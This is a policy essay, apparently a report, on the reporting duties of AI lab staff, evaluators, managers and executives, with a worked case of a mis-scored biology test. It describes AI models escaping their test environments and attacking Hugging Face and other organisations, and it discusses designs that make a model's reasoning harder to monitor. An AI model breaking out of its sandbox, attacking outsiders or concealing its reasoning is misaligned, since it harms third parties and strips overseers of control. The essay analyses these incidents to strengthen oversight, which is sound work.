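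| Chief executive | Postpone the release, or explain in writing why it is safe without the result | 24 hours after hearing from the committee | A valid result, or a signed explanation that the board has received | Delaware's duty to deal with red flags or report them; the signed explanation is adapted from SB 1047 |
| Director | Make sure such warnings reach the board automatically. Question the decision and stop the release if the answers are poor | Before the release | A valid result, a postponement, or an explanation the board has examined and accepted | Delaware's oversight duty and the OpenAI board's power to reverse decisions; the automatic warning is adapted from Anthropic's rule |

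The manager has told the evaluator that the date won't change. He may be right, and he can add his opinion when he forwards her note to the committee, but he must forward it. If he hasn't confirmed within 24 hours that the committee has the note, she sends it to them herself. She doesn't need to accuse him of anything or find out why he didn't confirm.

Even if everyone uses all the time allowed, the chief executive has to decide by the end of the fourth day. That leaves five days for a new test, which may not be enough if biologists have to grade the answers by hand. He can still release the model on time if he has other good evidence, such as a test by an outside laboratory. But he has to sign a written explanation of his reasoning, which is much harder to disown later than a remark in a meeting.

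The directors' duty might be stricter at OpenAI than elsewhere. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the company to restructure in 2025, they required its directors to consider only its mission, and not investors' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. On a strict reading, a director couldn't accept the faulty score to avoid the cost of a late launch. But OpenAI hasn't publicly explained which decisions count as safety and security decisions, as Not For Private Gain points out, so it is unclear whether choosing a launch date does.

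### People who don't fit the chain

If only the evaluator has opened the log, nobody else can raise the alarm. An anonymous channel would not help her much, because anyone who reads her report will know who wrote it. The monthly updates in the California rule that FindLaw reproduces would come too late for a release nine days away. She needs open protection from retaliation and a quick answer. She may also be mistaken, so her manager should have a second person read the log the same day.

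The executive whose staff kept the problem from him is harder to judge. They may have wanted to protect the launch, or thought the settings didn't matter. If he had taken reasonable steps to make sure he heard about problems with tests, the blame belongs with the people who hid this one. But he is partly responsible for not knowing if he had told his staff to bring him only problems they had already solved. The developer could require whoever ran each critical test to send the chief executive a short signed statement of the settings before the release. The evaluator's team would probably have noticed its mistake while filling one in. If someone lied on the form, the executive would have a fair defence.

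Contractors may see the same logs as employees but have much less protection. SB 53's protections for reporting cover only employees whose contracts are under California law, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. A broader bill in the Illinois General Assembly counted contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers as employees if their work involved assessing or managing the risk of critical harm.

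A contractor who found the wrong settings should have the same duty as the evaluator to make a first report. It would be unfair to also require her to follow up with the committee, because a company can punish a contractor simply by not hiring her again, and she would struggle to prove that this was the reason. Her duty could end once a named person at the developer confirms receiving her report.

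If the new model is a secret project, the evaluator could have a duty to report her concern to a manager who isn't allowed to know about the project. Each secret project therefore needs a named person outside its chain of command who has clearance to hear everything. The engineer who hears the story over lunch would only have to ask the evaluator whether the committee knows and, if she isn't sure, tell the named person that there may be a problem with a biology test.

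The named person could also combine reports from teams that aren't allowed to talk to each other. Each team may see only something that looks harmless, as the team that noticed the agents' message board did. An outside reviewer could do some of this work. Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies protect their secrets by recording which files the reviewer opens and keeping sensitive documents in a reading room. They also warn that employees may censor themselves when a reviewer asks questions.

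### Would people avoid knowing, or blame the manager?

A duty that depends on access gives staff a reason to avoid information that might trigger it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge before the Fukushima nuclear disaster in 2011. Staff at an AI developer could do the same if opening a log file exposed them to legal risk.

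People with authority should be required to ask about problems, so that ignorance is no excuse. For evaluators, the company can make reading the logs a scheduled task that somebody signs for, so that an unread log shows up as a missed task. These measures don't help with people who come across a problem by chance. An engineer who opens other teams' files out of curiosity is useful to the company, but may stop if each file could bring new obligations. The company should therefore ask little of people outside the chain, even though some of them will see important things.

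Another worry is that middle managers will become scapegoats. The manager in the faulty-test case didn't choose the release date, and he may be under pressure from someone who never writes anything down. Because it is simple to prove that a manager didn't forward an email, a graded scheme could easily end like the Davis-Besse prosecutions, which reached an engineering manager but no top executive.

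Forwarding the note is also simple for the manager. He can do it in five minutes without judging whether the fault matters, which makes him safer than a manager told only to escalate "promptly". Once he has sent it, the people above him are responsible for the release. This works only if the company enforces their duties too. If it disciplines managers for sending emails late but never questions executives who ignore them, the scheme protects executives, and staff would be right to resent it.

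### Too many reports, and too little agreement

If staying silent is risky for staff, they will report even minor concerns. A committee with two hundred reports to read in the week before a release might miss the one about the biology test. The board has even less time. Not For Private Gain notes that all members of OpenAI's safety committee are part-time, and finds no public evidence that they have staff to help them oversee the company.

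A narrow duty would reduce the number of reports. Under the illustrative scheme, staff must report only faults in results that a release depends on, and can raise everything else in the ordinary way. A small team could combine duplicates and pass on the serious cases, as long as it can't close a case about a critical test without telling the committee. Some reports would still be false alarms, but checking a test's settings takes only a few minutes, and it's worth doing to avoid releasing a model whose dangers nobody has measured. If the committee receives dozens of well-founded reports before one release, the company's testing is probably poor.

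People also disagree about what is unsafe. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to halt development if a model reaches a critical level of hacking ability, meaning roughly that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target without human help. After the attack on Hugging Face, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that experts said the company might already have passed that point. It was August before OpenAI announced a preliminary finding that a forthcoming model might have critical abilities. Should an employee who reached that conclusion in July have had a duty to report it?

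Law professors have had a similar argument about professional standards. Bryan Choi doubts that courts should judge AI engineers as they judge doctors, because the field is young and its members don't agree on standards. Sharma replies that no profession has complete standards, and that a minimum standard that rules out the worst practices is still worth having. Sharma's argument seems right for the faulty test. Well-informed people may disagree about how dangerous the model is, but none would think that scoring its refusals as failures to answer is a good way to measure the danger.

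A duty to report facts of this kind avoids most of the disagreement, but it leaves out much of what worries AI safety staff, such as the fear that the whole company is moving too fast. It is hard to write a fair rule that punishes someone for keeping that opinion to herself.

### Would anyone still take a safety job?

If evaluators could lose their careers over a missed log entry, some would move to teams that make models more capable, where they would face no such risk. The company would then have fewer people able to carry out the new duties. Senior safety jobs could be even less attractive if the people in them risked personal fines but had no power to delay a release.

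The scheme can reduce this danger in several ways. Engineers on other teams should have the same duty when they run a test that a release depends on, so that leaving safety work doesn't remove the duty. The company should punish junior staff only for deliberate silence, not for honest mistakes about whether a fault mattered. A head of safety should be answerable only for decisions they had the power to change. Sharma expects that personal liability for senior staff would create a market for insurance, as it has for doctors.

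Duties could also make safety jobs more attractive. William Saunders left OpenAI partly because he felt that people in power had ignored his ideas. Evaluators would have more influence if the company had to answer their reports. It is hard to know whether duties would attract more people than they drive away. They seem least likely to drive people away if the penalties get much heavier with authority, since executives have more power to avoid breaking the rules and are better paid for the risk.

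### Four ways to enforce the duty

Because AI staff hold no licence, somebody has to create one or find another way to enforce the duty.

| Method | Whom it can bind | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment contract | All employees, and contractors through their own agreements | Start quickly, and promise staff an answer as well as demanding reports | Make a company act against its own leaders |
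| Professional body | People who need a licence for their work | Discipline someone even if the employer approved of what she did | Bind executives who do no engineering |
| Statute | Anyone legislators choose | Apply the same duty at every company, with protection and penalties | Adapt quickly when testing methods change |
| Directors' and officers' duties | Directors and senior executives | Make leaders answerable without a licence or a new law | Bind evaluators or most managers, or punish carelessness |

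**Employment contracts** suit the evaluator and her manager best. Most American companies can already dismiss staff at will, so the main benefit of a written duty would be clarity. A contract can also give the evaluator something in return, such as a right to know within a day whether the committee has her note. But the company can change the terms, and it may not want to discipline a manager who kept a profitable launch on schedule.

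A company could make its promise more credible by including the same duties in the safety framework it publishes under SB 53. California's Attorney General could then seek a penalty from the company if a manager failed to escalate a report and nobody else intervened, though that risk also gives companies a reason to leave such duties out.

**A professional body** could take years to set up, but it would have the great advantage that a licence stays with a person when she changes employer. An evaluator could refuse to sign off a bad test because her licence was at stake, and her manager would know that any licensed replacement would have to refuse too. Under Sharma's proposal, though, the evaluator might not need a licence, because the board would decide whether testing a model counts as engineering, and people who explore the technology in research labs would be exempt. If the board applied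 that exemption to unreleased models, it could miss incidents like the one in July, which involved models OpenAI was still testing. Sharma also concedes that medical boards discipline too few doctors because they lack money and staff, and suggests giving enforcement to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission.

**A statute** could cover everyone in the chain and also protect them. It would also stop a careful company from losing business to one that asks nothing of its staff. But legislators would have to define a critical test in words that still make sense after testing methods change, which is difficult. They could leave that definition to a regulator, as New York has done with some of its reporting rules. State legislators may also be running out of time. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new obligations on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, audits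 and incident reports, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. It isn't clear whether a state could still impose a duty on an individual executive.

**Directors' and officers' duties** already bind the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic, but under Delaware's bad-faith standard a chief executive is not liable for mere carelessness. These duties are more useful when combined with the other methods. If the evaluator's contract ensures that her note reaches the chief executive and the board, and the chief executive ignores it, a claimant would have written proof that he knew of her concern.

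A developer could therefore adopt most of the scheme for evaluators and managers now, without a new law. The chief executive is the exception, because his own staff can hardly enforce a duty against him. If legislators want him to answer for releasing a model based on a test he never asked about, they will have to pass a statute that names him. They could reasonably start with the signature that SB 1047 would have required.

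## Whether the duty stops inside the company

Suppose the evaluator's note about the faulty biology test has reached the safety committee, the chief executive and the board. The chief executive still releases the model on schedule, without ordering a new test or signing an explanation, and the directors do not intervene. The illustrative scheme covers only internal reports, so it gives the evaluator no further steps. Does she owe anything to people outside the company?

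An employee who disagrees with the company's decision could accept it, take her concern to a public authority or independent evaluators, or speak publicly, perhaps while resigning. AI company staff tried most of these options in 2026, with mixed results.

### The case for each answer

The case for accepting the decision is that someone has to make it, and the chief executive may know things the evaluator doesn't, such as an outside laboratory's test results. If every overruled employee took their concern outside the company, the most alarmed employee would in effect have a veto.

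She has also promised to keep the company's secrets, and the company has good reasons to ask her to. AI companies attract spies. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions the arrest of a Saudi national accused of bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI. Outsiders who hold an AI company's secrets are targets too. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

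Trade secrets can matter for safety as well as profit. In November, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended withholding details of how AI was speeding up the company's research. He wrote that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Disclosure to the press can also weaken trust among colleagues. Researchers who expect their doubts to appear in a newspaper will stop writing them down, which would leave an evaluator with fewer candid messages to learn from. OpenAI's research leaders wrote in October that their work needed "a high degree of trust", according to Financial Express.

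These are reasons for the evaluator to be careful about what she reveals and to whom. But she can report that her team used the wrong settings without disclosing the model's weights, the training method or any test questions, so confidentiality seldom justifies staying silent. It is a better argument against going public, because announcing that a company has released a model without knowing whether it can help build a biological weapon might encourage someone to try using it for that.

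A public authority can keep secrets, demand documents and take a company to court. California's Attorney General is the obvious one for the evaluator to contact, and SB 53 protects her if she reports with reasonable cause. OpenAI has also made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware about its safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain argues that these commitments cover decisions such as how to test an unreleased model and how soon to resume testing after an incident.

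Delmas's test for a duty to report was whether the authorities have the will and the power to act. California showed at least the will when it sued OpenAI in November 2026. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported. But the lawsuit came about four months after the attack, and the evaluator has nine days at most. Her best hope would be a quick phone call from Bonta's office asking which version of the model the team had tested.

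It may not be fair to expect the evaluator to prompt that call. Britain's finance rules put the duty to tell a regulator mainly on senior managers. If AI companies had the same rule, a head of safety would have to tell the Attorney General when the chief executive overruled her, and the evaluator could leave the reporting to her. The rule wouldn't help if the head of safety agreed with the chief executive.

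Independent evaluators understand test logs better than most government lawyers do, and they already handle confidential material. They would see at once why it matters that the scoring program counted refusals as failures. However, they can't stop a release, and SB 53 doesn't list them among the people a covered employee may safely tell. If the company's evaluator goes to them without its permission, that law doesn't protect her.

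Speaking publicly is the remaining option when the authorities are slow and the evaluators can't publish. People who bear a risk also have some claim to know about it. But an employee can't take back a public statement if she turns out to be wrong, and most readers can't check it, which is partly why De George set strict conditions for going public. If she also resigns, she ends her own complicity, in Davis's sense.

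### The warning that executives set aside

Two OpenAI employees warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The New York Times reported this in September 2026, in an article that DT Next republished as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the company added no new security measures. Months after the emails, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and several other organisations.

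OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told The Times that the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He said it recognised "a need to move faster" on security, had slowed some development and was strengthening its testing systems. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it isn't a disinterested party. But its reporters saw the messages, and Pusateri didn't deny the exchange in his published reply. According to Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, OpenAI's own technical report on the attack, published in August, also showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

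The executives answered a concern about danger by talking about the schedule. The manager in the faulty-test case does the same when he says the date won't change. This suggests that staff can treat an internal report as having failed once someone with authority has had time to reply and has not addressed the danger. If the executives had said that another team was already monitoring the models, that would have answered the concern, even if the two employees disagreed with the answer.

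We can't infer from one warning that came true how many others the executives were right to dismiss. The employees also seem to have warned about weak monitoring in general, and nothing in the Times's account suggests that they foresaw an attack on another company, so it is harder to argue that they owed the public a warning in the spring.

The two employees could still have gone to the board's Safety and Security Committee inside the company, since the Times describes warnings only to executives. The Attorney General was a less promising choice, because a general complaint about monitoring might not have counted as a specific and substantial danger under SB 53. OpenAI had no embedded evaluators at the time. The employees talked to the press only after the attack. They probably owed the committee a report, if they didn't make one, but the executives who had already read their emails seem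 much more at fault.

OpenAI's critics don't think the public can rely on the company to disclose such problems itself. Koch and his co-writers point out that OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it, and refused to tell members of Congress about other incidents. OpenAI has a partial defence in the Hugging Face case, because for part of that time it had nothing to disclose. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

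Outsiders who report problems to OpenAI have also had trouble. In September, the security analyst Patrick Wardle and his colleagues used the company's official programme to report a flaw that could expose users' chat logs. Wardle told the Times that the report languished until he contacted OpenAI's security chief and friends who worked there. Informal contacts like these can get a problem fixed quickly, but companies worry that secrets leak through them.

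### Why OpenAI fired three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak's and Balesni's jobs had included talking to people outside the company. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR while it investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR staff and a contractor spent six days in OpenAI's offices, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read.

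That agreement concerned what researchers call monitorability. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and staff can read it to find out why a model misbehaved, as OpenAI's researchers did when they investigated the attack. Some newer designs could produce more capable models that write down less of their reasoning.

The dispute began with a leak about one of these designs. According to the Wall Street Journal's account, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the news site The Information reported on 1 September that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made its reasoning less visible. To find the source, OpenAI's security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. It found that some of them had used disappearing messages on the app Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, who was then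 chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. METR had hired him as a contractor for its investigation. He denies being the source.

The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason and put none of them in writing.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He dealt with an outsider through unapproved channels | He followed company policies as they stood, while OpenAI was still writing rules for an unprecedented investigation |
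| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission to talk to Greenblatt, removed company secrets from what he shared, and kept his managers informed |
| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes |

OpenAI says all three broke "clear policies" on sensitive information, and that it found a breach of trust beyond what they have described. It denies firing them for raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that using Signal was not approved but was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account in itself, which makes Wang's dismissal especially hard to understand from outside.

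In their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to The Information. They urge the company to embed outside auditors as it promised, avoid making models harder to monitor, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They worry that conduct OpenAI treated as normal in September could now get someone fired. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations.

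It is hard to say who is right. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks OpenAI's explanations look like a pretext, because the three fired researchers heard different, weak reasons in simultaneous meetings. He may be right, but a single leak investigation could also find three separate breaches. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi is also sceptical of the company but accepts that it might have legal and ethical reasons for not explaining itself. OpenAI had already fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

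OpenAI could settle part of the dispute, without discussing anyone's conduct, by publishing the rules on outside contact that applied in August. Korbak's defence would be weaker if those rules plainly banned Signal, but OpenAI could hardly call them clear if they didn't mention it.

Justified or not, the dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking up. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone with a grievance, but it is easy to believe, because employees who can't tell which conversation got Korbak fired will probably have fewer such conversations.

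Balesni's case is the hardest for any rule to handle, because the danger he worried about was a trade secret. The evaluator can describe the wrong settings without revealing anything valuable, but someone who fears that a new design will make a model impossible to monitor can't say much about the danger without describing the design. A general warning against such designs, like the proposal Balesni says he shared, is about all that person can say.

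Staff who work with outsiders therefore need written rules on which channels to use, what they may never share, and whom to ask when unsure. They also need to know that the company won't punish them for following the answer they get. Until a company has such rules, a duty to be candid with evaluators would be unfair, because an employee could be punished for saying too little or too much. Employees have some responsibility too. Disappearing messages may be good security practice, as Korbak says, but they also destroy the best proof that someone kept the company's secrets.

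### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

METR's early work with AI companies was informal. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes pilot projects with OpenAI and Anthropic and calls for formal arrangements that would guarantee evaluators access.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced such an arrangement. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it can't publish all safety-relevant information because some would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the information to evaluators, who can give the public their conclusions.

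On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called employee-like access for evaluators "a great idea" and promised to provide it. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. OpenAI's terms are much narrower than Anthropic's. The table, based on the reports discussed below it, compares what METR can do at Anthropic with what Apollo can do at OpenAI.

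| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can talk to them** | Staff generally, as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk | Pre-approved staff; for anyone else, Apollo must involve OpenAI first |
| **What is off limits** | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and matters outside an agreed scope |
| **What they can publish** | Findings on risks, incidents and company practices, with narrow redactions | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
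| **Use of what staff tell them** | No special restriction announced | Only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and that METR may publicly criticise any redactions. Anthropic withholds model architecture because evaluators may also work for its rivals and it fears leaks. It says it generally tries to share such details after an internal review when the risk justifies it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. An Anthropic researcher with Balesni's worry would therefore need the company's approval before describing a new design to METR.

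At OpenAI, an employee who isn't on the approved list can't talk privately with Apollo, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Apollo may also tell the public when OpenAI refuses to confirm something Apollo learned from staff, as thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This is useful, but it won't reassure an employee who is afraid of being identified.

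Suppose the evaluator in the faulty-test case worked at Anthropic. She could show the log to one of METR's staff without breaching confidentiality, and METR could tell her whether the settings mattered. At OpenAI, her name would first have to be on the list. OpenAI's initial assessments also focus on whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards work, so a biology test might fall outside every assessor's scope.

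Even under Anthropic's arrangement, the evaluator best qualified to judge a biology test needs the company's approval to publish. That evaluator is SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, but Anthropic says it may expand the nonprofit's access and publication rights later.

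Evaluators who depend on a company's invitation can still criticise it, and METR has done so at least once. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public can learn what METR concluded but can't check much of the reasoning. The companies also choose their own evaluators, and a future chief executive could stop inviting the ones who find problems.

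Embedded evaluators weaken the usual excuses for staying silent. An employee who talks to METR at Anthropic isn't leaking, and she reaches someone who understands the evidence. If she has told the people with authority and they haven't addressed the danger, it is reasonable to say she owes METR the same note she gave them. It isn't reasonable to say this of an OpenAI employee who isn't on Apollo's list, because her employer would hear of the conversation when it had barely begun.

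### Leaving or staying to object

Jacob Coxon researched how to train AI models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before he resigned in September. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but felt locked in a race.

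Coxon objected to the companies' overall direction, which he could do without revealing a secret. A duty to report a hidden danger would not have applied to him, since executives at both companies knew about the race and had discussed its risks. But he reached the public, which an internal memo could not have done. Two of his colleagues, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with parts of what he had written and stayed at Anthropic. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

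The resignation's effect is hard to measure. Within days, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both backed slowing frontier AI development. But Amodei had already signed a statement on the subject in July, and news of other incidents was spreading. Coxon told the Journal that METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had shocked him shortly before he left. Insiders and outside evaluators seem to have reinforced each other. METR published facts that Coxon could not have released himself, and his resignation got far more people to pay attention.

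Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that the public won't support restraint while only the companies can see the most advanced work. He writes that an AI company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He wants companies to disclose more, report near misses and submit to independent assessment. He gave up an employee's view of Anthropic when he moved to METR, but he can now spend all his time checking AI companies.

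In October, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio asked other safety-minded staff to leave too. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' aim of shipping the next model. He concedes that staff have real reasons to stay, because insiders have far more information and resources than the public. Those who leave could go to LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI, which had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany.

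Bengio's argument is strongest for someone whose safety work mainly helps the company release models sooner. It is much weaker for the evaluator, because if she had left a month earlier, perhaps nobody would have read the log. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised problems, so staff who stay can sometimes change a decision.

Wiblin thinks employees should object loudly inside their companies and sometimes quit and speak out. He argues that companies listen partly because many of their people want to do the right thing and partly because they fear losing staff who are hard to replace. That fear depends on some people leaving. Coxon's resignation may therefore have given more influence to Hubinger and Marks, who stayed.

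Staff can also speak out together without leaving. "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI development. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed by the next day, and 394 OpenAI employees eventually signed. Wang guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10 per cent of all frontier lab staff. Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and senior researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind.

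A company can't easily punish hundreds of people for signing something that its own leaders signed. The statement also suits a problem that no company can solve alone, since a company that slowed down by itself would expect its rivals to overtake it. But it got so many signatures partly because its demands are so modest. It contains no call for any company to slow down now, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that the signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause. It also reveals no particular danger, so signing it couldn't substitute for reporting a faulty test.

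Signing was also a small part of what Amodei could do. A junior researcher who wants her company to be more careful can sign a statement or complain, but a chief executive can change the release date.

In an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Bagiński and Buteau address staff who joined AI companies to reduce the risk of extinction and who privately think the AI race is unacceptable. They argue that all such staff should say so publicly and support a ban on artificial general intelligence, at least until people know how to build it safely. They say influential staff should also push their company to let employees speak without retaliation, and tell the public if they fail.

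Bagiński and Buteau argue that when worried insiders keep quiet, outsiders can't tell how widespread the worry is. They add that silence gives cover to people who joined for other motives, and that working inside a lab may gradually change what someone believes. Marks wrote of his industry that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", which supports asking more of senior people in particular. If he is right, the people whose views would carry the most weight are also holding back the most, unless they have already spoken.

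The demand that leaders disclose whether their staff can speak freely is the best part of the proposal. A leader can meet it in a sentence, without revealing trade secrets. A duty for everyone to publicly support a ban is harder to defend, even for people who privately favour one, because a researcher may reasonably think she can do more by keeping her managers' trust. Bagiński and Buteau also want others to be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who join a lab and stay silent, which seems unfair to an employee whose visa depends on her job.

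### What evidence would settle when an outside report is owed

The most useful evidence would be how often executives are wrong when they reject a warning. Newspapers report the warnings that came true, like the one about monitoring at OpenAI, but not the hundreds that may have come to nothing. A company could record every serious internal warning, its response, and what an independent check later found. If the checks regularly confirmed warnings that executives had dismissed, staff would have much less reason to accept a refusal. If executives usually turned out to have had a good reason that the employee couldn't see, an outside report should remain optional.

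What recipients do with the reports also matters. Nobody knows how quickly California's Attorney General would respond to a technical complaint nine days before a release, or whether anyone in his office could read the log. The Attorney General's annual summaries, due from January 2027, would be more useful if they included response times. Evaluators could publish how many concerns staff brought them and how many of those they checked before a release.

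Most Anthropic staff can talk freely to METR, while only approved OpenAI staff can talk to Apollo. If METR regularly learns of faults through ordinary conversations and Apollo doesn't, that would support giving evaluators open access to staff, although the companies and their assessors differ in other ways too.

Companies could also show how much damage outside reports do. When they cite the danger of leaks, they rarely distinguish between disclosures to evaluators, regulators, journalists and spies. If evaluators almost never leak the secrets they are given, there would be little reason to stop an employee from showing them a log. A serious leak from an evaluator would be a reason to send such reports to a public authority instead.

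Lawmakers can impose a duty on senior staff before they have all of this evidence. A head of safety has more of the facts than the evaluator does and can better judge whether the chief executive had a good answer. Lawmakers could reasonably start by requiring the head of safety to report outside the company when the chief executive releases a model on the basis of a test she knows is invalid. Whether the evaluator should also have to report outside the company depends on whether anyone outside would act on her report in time.

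## Whether duties and seniority make people report: the evidence

People who want AI staff to have a duty to report assume the duty would change what staff do. Those who want heavier duties for senior people also assume senior people would carry them out. Almost all the evidence on either point comes from outside AI, mostly from laboratory games, records of corporate fraud, and surveys of doctors, auditors and civil servants.

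### What a bare duty does in the laboratory

Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing: Incentives and situational determinants*, compared duties, rewards and fines in a game with 505 participants at a German university. Each player in a group of five started with 100 points. One player could switch to a split that raised his own total and one other player's to 120, cut a third player's to 60, and left the other two at 100. Three players saw his choice and could report it to the fifth, who could take points away from him. Reporting cost six points, or 30 euro cents.

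Some groups played with no incentive to report, and others with a reward for reporting or a fine for silence. In one version, the instructions simply told the three witnesses that they were obliged to report. The table shows the percentage willing to report.

| | Witnesses who gained | Unaffected witnesses | Witnesses who lost | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 12 | 18 | 71 | 33 |
| Duty only | 47 | 41 | 76 | 55 |
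| Reward of 10 points | 44 | 88 | 100 | 77 |
| Reward of 50 points | 78 | 94 | 94 | 89 |
| Fine of 10 points | 87 | 93 | 93 | 91 |
| Fine of 50 points | 94 | 89 | 100 | 94 |

Adding one sentence to the instructions therefore raised reporting from a third to just over half, although nobody punished those who ignored it. The increase was largest among witnesses who had gained from the misconduct, but each group of witnesses had only 17 people under the duty, so the differences between groups could easily be chance. If the pattern is real, it is encouraging for AI companies, whose employees often hold shares and so gain from a successful release.

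Fines worked best, but Schmolke and Utikal warn against copying them. In their game, a witness who stayed silent when it was their turn to decide always paid a fine, but real employers rarely know who kept quiet. An AI company's access records could sometimes show that an evaluator had opened an alarming log, but not that an executive had avoided asking about it, so fines would again fall mainly on the people with the least power.

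The game also leaves out most of what makes reporting hard, including the risk to one's career. The witnesses were anonymous, could clearly see what the other player had done, and risked only pennies.

### What employees predict they would do

In *The incentives matrix* (2010), Feldman and Lobel ran a more realistic test with a series of experimental surveys. They asked a representative panel of more than 2,000 employees to imagine discovering illegal conduct by their employer, and varied the law described to them. Some read that the law protected people who reported, while others read about a duty to report, a fine for not reporting, or a high or low reward for reporting.

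In Feldman and Lobel's survey, people who already felt strongly about the misconduct gave similar answers whatever the law was. Those who felt less strongly were most willing to report under a fine or a high reward. In some cases, offering money reduced reporting, perhaps because people who would have reported on principle didn't want to look as if they were selling information. Schmolke and Utikal found no such drop, although even their smaller reward was larger than the cost of reporting. They also note that the differences between the legal regimes in Feldman and Lobel's survey were rather small.

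If AI evaluators are like the strongly motivated group, a duty may have little effect on whether they report. Many joined because they worry about dangerous models, and probably need protection and a prompt answer more than an instruction to report. A duty could matter more for a colleague who would rather not get involved.

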